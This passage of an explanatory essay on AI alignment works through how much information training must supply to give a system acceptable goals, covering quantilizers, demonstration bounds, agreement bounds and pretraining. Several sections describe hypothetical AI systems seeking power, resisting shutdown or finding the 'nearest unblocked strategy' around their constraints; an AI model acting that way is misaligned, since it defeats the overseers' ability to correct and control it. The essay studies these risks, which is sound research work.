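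He adds that this argument isn't airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the connection breaks down. One simple mechanism is that a bigger search finds more errors. Suppose the agent's ratings are unreliable on one outcome in a thousand, and one in a hundred of those is rated higher than any good outcome. An agent that considers a thousand outcomes has about a 1% chance of finding one of these overrated outcomes. If it considers 100,000, it will find one on average, and if it considers ten million, it will find about a hundred and almost certainly choose one of them.

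The test therefore multiplies the size of the search by the share of outcomes on which the goal is unreliable and by the chance that an unreliable rating beats the best reliable one. If the result is well below 1, a nearly right goal is probably good enough. If it is far above 1, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the goal's errors. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* reaches a similar conclusion about predicted values, that "blind spots, not average error, dominate" once a predictor is otherwise accurate.

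The more wrong a goal is, the less optimization it takes for the results to go bad. An agent that wants only paperclips does little of value even if it barely tries, but one with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave just like an honest agent until it searches through very unusual options. Paperclip examples therefore make mild optimization look more dangerous than it would be for an AI system whose goals were close to human ones.

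Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Two people's values differ at least slightly, so by the argument's logic each should expect a world optimized for the other's values to be nearly worthless. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and those who want only to minimize suffering agree about most everyday choices, but at the extreme, the first group wants a universe full of bliss and the second may prefer an empty one. However, Carlsmith thinks that very many people, given the power to optimize the world, would create a far better one than a world full of paperclips. If so, either the argument is too strong, or people's values are similar enough that a world optimized for one person's values would still be worth a lot to others.

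Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs that limit optimization, such as the *quantilizer*, which Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available actions and picks one at random from the top share q, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. In the world with a million outcomes, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% gets an average value of 0.995, because the ruinous outcome is only one of 10,000 candidates. The average falls to 0.9 if it picks from the top ten outcomes, and to zero if it picks only the top one.

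More generally, a quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random draw. If one action in a million is ruinous, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a ruinous action. The same limit applies to excellent actions. If one action in ten billion is excellent, this quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of taking one. A quantilizer is therefore useful only if the random draw already produces good actions reasonably often, for example because it imitates what competent people do.

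### Refusing actions instead of choosing futures

A goal can also be about what an agent does rather than what the world becomes. Carlsmith wants developers to build a system with goals of this kind, one that follows instructions and turns down chances to resist shutdown or seize power. He thinks these goals leave much more room for error because they don't need to include an accurate picture of the best possible future.

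Even perfect values about the future would not provide this kind of safety. Carlsmith argues that an AI system that shared people's long-term goals exactly would still have a reason to take over, because power would help it achieve them. But a system with strange motives could be safe if it refused to seek power in the situations it actually met, or if its odd behaviour in those situations did no great harm. Motives that would produce bizarre results in some situations would therefore not necessarily produce a catastrophe in practice.

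This amounts to replacing a requirement on every feasible outcome with a requirement on the situations a system encounters, which is much easier to meet as long as the system isn't looking for exceptions. But people will also want AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years without breaking the law. A system that pursues profit hard has a reason to look for plans that its constraints don't cover.

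Carlsmith discusses the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, or nearest unblocked neighbour. If developers give a system an aversion to lying, it may find a way to gain power that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. If they forbid that too, its next-best plan is still available. He notes that the worry would apply even to a system with human virtues if it had enough routes to power, since at least one route would probably be compatible with all of its principles.

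A system's principles fail if they leave even one route to power open, so the probabilities of blocking each route multiply, as they do for a goal that must pass on every dimension. If the principles block each route with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, they block all of them 90% of the time if there are ten routes, but only 0.004% of the time if there are a thousand. A general reluctance to seek power might block most routes at once, but a flaw in it could also open many.

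Carlsmith thinks a weak aversion to breaking a rule would be outweighed when the stakes are high, while an absolute one could leave a system obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of breaking it. He prefers strong but limited aversions, together with restrictions on what the system can do. In the example, restrictions that cut the number of routes from a thousand to ten would raise the chance of blocking every route from 0.004% to 90%, without improving the system's motives. He expects these restrictions to work better for AI systems of intermediate ability than for ones that could take over easily in many ways.

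## Turning the fraction into the information that training must supply

A random draw with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of success will practically never succeed, but developers train with examples, ratings and corrections, each of which rules out some of the possible goals. The logarithm of the fraction of goals that are acceptable measures how much training must narrow the possibilities.

### From a fraction to a number of bits

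One bit of information cuts a set of possibilities in half. If half of all goals are acceptable, singling them out takes one bit, and if a quarter are, it takes two. An acceptable fraction F therefore requires log₂(1/F) bits. When every dimension must be right, F is ε^d, so training must supply d × log₂(1/ε) bits.

With a thousand dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, training must supply about 3.32 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits in total. That is 415 bytes, roughly seventy words of plain English text. Doubling the number of dimensions shrinks the fraction of acceptable goals from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ but only doubles the information required, to 830 bytes.

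| Target | Acceptable fraction | Bits required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions, tolerance 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 33 |
| 100 dimensions, tolerance 0.5 | 8×10⁻³¹ | 100 |
| 1,000 dimensions, tolerance 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 |
| 1,000 dimensions, tolerance 0.99 | 4×10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| A direction within 60 degrees, 1,000 dimensions | 10⁻⁶⁴ | 213 |

The conversion works for any distribution over goals. The example with a thousand dimensions of shrinking spread, which had an effective dimension of about five, requires only 18 bits. The estimated chance of drawing a near-copy of Pythia 31M at random converts to 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes, and ordinary training supplied all of it.

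The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the whole problem as getting enough bits about human values to narrow a vast space of possible designs to the ones that respect those values. One critic replied that such bits are plentiful, since footage of almost anything, or any page of the internet, contains information about what people want. The critic saw the problem as that nobody knows how to give a very capable AI system any particular goal, so the bits can't be used. Wentworth thought this was the same problem, because having a bit about something just means being able to halve the search for it.

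The critic compared the situation to a fast connection to someone who speaks another language, where there is plenty of capacity but translation is difficult. Wentworth granted that getting enough bits is less of a problem than getting bits that are actually about human values. This limits what we can learn from the 415-byte figure, which is the message length only if the sender and receiver already share a code for human values. Nobody has such a code, in which the first few bits would give the right weight on novelty, the next few the right weight on conscious experience, and so on.

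Wentworth also separates human values from whatever generates them. The values may take a lot of information to describe, while the inborn machinery that produces them from a lifetime of experience may be fairly simple. An AI system with that machinery and similar experience could in principle develop human values, within the normal variation between people. Commenters doubted that anyone could isolate the machinery. Thyroid genes have little to do with the brain, but thyroid disorders change people's moods and therefore the values they express. Stone Age values also differed from modern ones, so culture must supply some of the information.

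### Why feedback matters more than the fraction

Forethought uses its aircraft comparison to argue that a search for a narrow target can succeed. It adds that natural selection found working wings more than once, although few possible genomes code for them. Both engineers and natural selection got feedback along the way. A builder can see that a glider that stays up for ten seconds is better than one that stays up for five, long before anyone builds an aircraft that can cross an ocean.

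Opening a lock with a ten-digit code can take 10 billion tries if each try reveals only whether the whole code is right. The first failed try rules out one code in ten billion, which provides about 1.4×10⁻¹⁰ of a bit, while finding the code requires about 33 bits.

Suppose the lock has a light beside each digit that turns green when that digit is right. Someone who works through the digits one at a time needs at most 100 tries, and someone who enters ten zeros, then ten ones, and so on needs at most ten. The first try yields 4.7 bits on average. With a thousand digits, opening the lock could take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries without the lights but takes at most 10,000 with them, even one digit at a time.

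Even if the lock shows only how many digits are right, not which ones, a person who changes one digit at a time and watches the count will still finish in fewer than 100 tries. This is closer to gradient descent, which follows a single number, the error on the training data.

One of Wentworth's readers asked how people ever accomplish anything if search spaces are so vast and most things that look like solutions aren't. Another reader answered that everyday problems usually have a short description. A manager, for example, can tell a team what to do without specifying anybody's muscle movements. People get many tries at unsolved scientific problems. A team looking for a drug can test thousands of compounds against the condition it wants to treat, and each test narrows the search.

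Developers can get feedback on each value when they can see and judge a system's behaviour, since they can mark a lie separately from an unhelpful answer. They may get only a single verdict on everything at once when the question is what a system would do with enough power to reshape the world, and they might not get a second try if that verdict is bad.

Forethought doesn't treat aircraft as proof that people will hit the target, because people agree on whether a plane flies but not on what makes a future good. It compares today's moral agreement to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but slightly different headings would leave them far apart after a hundred miles. Still, the essay's arguments about people aiming at good futures and trading with one another led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival,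 from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

### Dimensions that training never tests

Suppose training gives good feedback on all but m of the value dimensions and none on those m. Even if training settles the tested dimensions completely, every remaining goal fits the training data, whatever its values on the other m. If those goals are distributed uniformly over the untested dimensions, only a fraction ε^m of them is acceptable, where ε is the tolerance on each dimension. With m = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 1 in 100,000, however many dimensions were tested.

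The exponential argument still applies here. Training has supplied about 3,305 of the 3,322 bits, but without the other 17, nearly every surviving goal is unacceptable. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it tests only dimensions that training has already settled. Even a few examples that test the remaining dimensions can help a great deal. For example, the game-playing agent that ignored its coin had only one untested dimension, and a small change to its training was enough to correct it.

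A commenter on Wentworth's talk made a similar point about software. Most programs that compile, look right to a reviewer and pass some tests for sorting a list would still fail on some untested input, such as a list containing a prime number above 13. People nevertheless trust a simple program that passes a varied set of tests, and they are usually right to. The commenter wondered what the equivalent would be for a plan to preserve human values.

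The 1 in 100,000 figure depends on an assumption, just as trust in simple programs depends on an assumption about how programs go wrong. When several goals fit the training data equally well, the learner's bias determines which one it acquires. If that bias gives each untested dimension an independent 90% chance of being right, 59% of the goals that training produces are acceptable. If the chance is 1%, the share is 1 in 10 billion. A learner that tends to acquire human values as a whole, as in the mixture example, would get the untested dimensions right along with the tested ones. But a proxy goal that matches human values on everything training tests would also pass.

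Developers can shift this bias. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies what it calls the alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a model draws from when it plays a particular character. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems in the training data. Ordinary text about AI made the models more misaligned when a prompt told them that they were AI assistants. Extra text about AI behaving well made them more aligned, and the improvement persisted through later training. The experiments measured behaviour on test questions, so they don't show what the models would do on a dimension that no test covers. But they show that the bias depends partly on the training text, a dependence that the uniform distribution leaves out.

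### How many demonstrations are enough

A learner can also get this information by watching people. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* estimates how many demonstrations this would take, using a bound that Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an expert, such as a good driver, whose goal is a weighted sum of k known features, like avoiding collisions and staying in the middle lane. The learner doesn't know the weights, but must do nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's goal.

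Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(a(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where k is the number of features, a is the largest acceptable shortfall, γ is again the discount per step, and δ is now the acceptable chance of failure. With a = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 1.2×10⁸ demonstrations for 10 features and 2×10¹⁰ for 1,000. The post concludes that we are doomed if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, but that values with only about ten dimensions might be learnable.

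The theorem gives a number that is sufficient, but a much smaller number might be too, so it doesn't support "at least". Even taken at face value, the formula grows as k log k, which is far slower than exponential. The number it gives for a thousand features is about 180 times the number for ten.

Most of that growth comes from the method of proof. Each demonstration gives a noisy reading of every feature's total, and averaging m readings shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√m. Abbeel and Ng require the combined squared error over all k features to be small, which confines the errors to a ball. The error allowed on each feature then shrinks as 1/√k, which multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by k. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, require only that the largest error be small, which confines the errors to a box. This is enough because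 the weights add up to 1, so the total loss can't exceed the largest error. The number of demonstrations then grows only as log k. They assume the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, but dropping that assumption only roughly doubles the number of features, which barely changes log k.

The choice of a matters even more. When each step's reward is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted total can reach 100, so a = 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum, though the post describes it as a 10% tolerance. A 10% tolerance would be a = 10. The table applies both proofs to both settings, leaving out some smaller error terms from the second proof.

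| Bound | Acceptable shortfall, out of 100 | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1 | 1.2×10⁸ | 2.1×10¹⁰ |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.1 | 1.1×10⁸ | 1.9×10⁸ |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire | 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

The 20 billion demonstrations become 19,000 with a looser standard and a better proof, although human values have a thousand dimensions in both cases.

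A counting argument gives the minimum number of yes-or-no answers a learner needs if it gets no other information. After n answers, the learner can end up with at most 2^n different goals. Each goal is acceptable for at most a share ε^d of the places where human values might be. To succeed wherever they are, the learner needs at least d × log₂(1/ε) answers, or 3,322 for a thousand dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1. It could succeed with 4,000 by asking four times per dimension which half of the remaining range contains the right value. This works only if somebody can answer such questions correctly. Answering them is hard, which is one reason people turn to demonstrations.

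The post also argues that human values probably do have few dimensions, because evolution had to steer behaviour through a small number of narrow channels in the brain. One commenter cited work on emergent misalignment, in which one or a few directions in a model's internal activity control whether it behaves badly in general. Another replied that a model probably has very few directions for "elephant" as well, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number, because the direction works only if the rest of the network already represents what an elephant is. The first commenter accepted this but said the information needed to specify goodness still has an upper limit, since a model that fits in 8 gigabytes contains a decent representation of goodness and of a great many other things.

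Both theorems assume that the learner already knows the features. Abbeel and Ng count only the demonstrations needed to weigh them. A learner that also had to work out what friendship or autonomy is would need more information, which neither formula includes.

### Learning a goal from its effects

In Statistical Utility Mechanics, a model based on ideas from statistical physics, people learn what an AI system wants by watching what it does. The state of the world is a list of d numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. People and the AI system each have a goal vector and want the state to lie far along it. An agent's power is how far, in bits, it can shift the distribution of states from the default. A system with 10 bits of power can move the average state 3.7 standard deviations along its goal vector, and people gain a share of that movement equal to the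 cosine similarity between the two goals.

If the system's goal starts in a random direction, people have to turn it towards their own. In numerical estimates, the optimization needed to reach any chosen cosine similarity grows linearly with d. The share of directions within a given angle leads to the same conclusion. Getting within 60 degrees takes about 24 bits at d = 100 and 213 at d = 1,000.

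The author reaches a gloomier conclusion than linear growth alone suggests by assuming that the bits come from people letting the system act, seeing what happens, and adjusting its goal. In the model, each action reveals at most as many bits about the system's goal as the system has bits of power. With 10 bits of power and a thousand dimensions, people would have to watch at least 22 actions to collect 213 bits, and with ten thousand dimensions more than 200. The system does harm in the meantime, so the total harm also grows linearly with the number of dimensions. If people can't fully undo the actions of a system smarter than they are, the author expects harm to rise very steeply around human level.

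This result depends on the assumption that people learn only from a system's effects on the real world. Developers also learn from training data and from tests in settings where mistakes do little harm. Those sources would supply many of the bits before the system had any power, although only about behaviour that appears in the tests.

### Reaching agreement with people

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, about M objectives. The agents exchange messages until every pair agrees about every objective to within a margin t, with high enough probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as M × N² × log(1/t), even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

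The earlier, longer version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), puts the requirement for a single pair of agents at about log₂((1 − δ)/2t) bits per objective, where t is the margin and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, each objective needs about 3.25 bits, and a thousand objectives need about 3,250. This is close to the 3,322 bits from the simple geometry because a margin of t is a tolerance of ε = 2t, so the total is again d × log₂(1/ε), apart from the small correction for failure.

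Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and that people should agree on a short list instead. The first bound supports this only if the list of objectives is astronomically long. With a thousand objectives and one AI system that must agree separately with each of 8 billion people, the bound is about 26 trillion bits, or 3 terabytes, which would fit on one hard drive. Nayebi's example of an intractable case has a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

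A second bound also depends on the number of states, D, but applies to a narrower class of conversations, in which one bit of a message can change an agent's beliefs by only a limited factor and the agents first have to reconcile their different starting beliefs. The number of bits required then also grows as M × N² × D × ν, where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. D doubles with every on-off switch, as at the railway junction, so it can be enormous. With a thousand objectives, fifty switches and ν = 0.1, the bound is around 10¹⁷ bits per pair of agents, ignoring a constant factor.

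This requirement disappears if the agents start with the same beliefs, since ν is then zero. An AI system that has learned from human writing presumably starts much closer to people than an arbitrary agent would, though nobody has measured ν for one. The bound is also a worst case. Some objectives and starting beliefs require that many bits, but ordinary objectives, which treat most states in similar ways, may require far fewer. Nayebi's advice to concentrate checks on the situations that matter most for safety, instead of spreading them evenly, still seems sound, because a limited number of samples will miss rare states in which a mistake would do great harm.

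### Bits that pretraining has already supplied

A reader of Nayebi's work suggested that needing many bits is less of a problem if most of alignment happens during pretraining. Human values could be large, complicated and fragile, yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining text, so developers would have to supply only a pointer to them. Nayebi replied that the bound still applies, because a pointer is an index into a large space of hypotheses, and building that index requires resolving the same ambiguity earlier. The reader agreed, but added that pretraining on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

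Both seem right. The bound covers all the bits, whatever their source, while the difficulty for developers depends on the bits still missing after pretraining. The 3,322 bits in the geometric calculation are about 3 trillionths of 10¹⁵ bits.

Measurements on ordinary tasks suggest that the information a pretrained model still lacks can be small. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use a pretrained model, and only what is added to the model counts toward the length, such as a compressed prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any addition.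 Adding 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. The smaller Olmo3 7B improved at translating English into French with 3,992 bits.

Higher scores required far more information. Raising the large model's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of up to about 1.2 million bits, and much longer programs brought no substantial further gain. Another model, SmolLM3, reached its best score on the maths problems only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, the models scored higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of the increase in scores may have come from training on the same kind of problem, since the post-training data included examples for GSM8K.

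These figures are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They also leave out the work needed to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could pick good short programs by scoring each candidate, because a computer can check the answers to maths problems. There are 2⁴³⁵⁸ strings of 4,358 bits. If a similarly short string would point a pretrained model at human values, developers would still need a way to tell it from the others, including on the dimensions they can't score.
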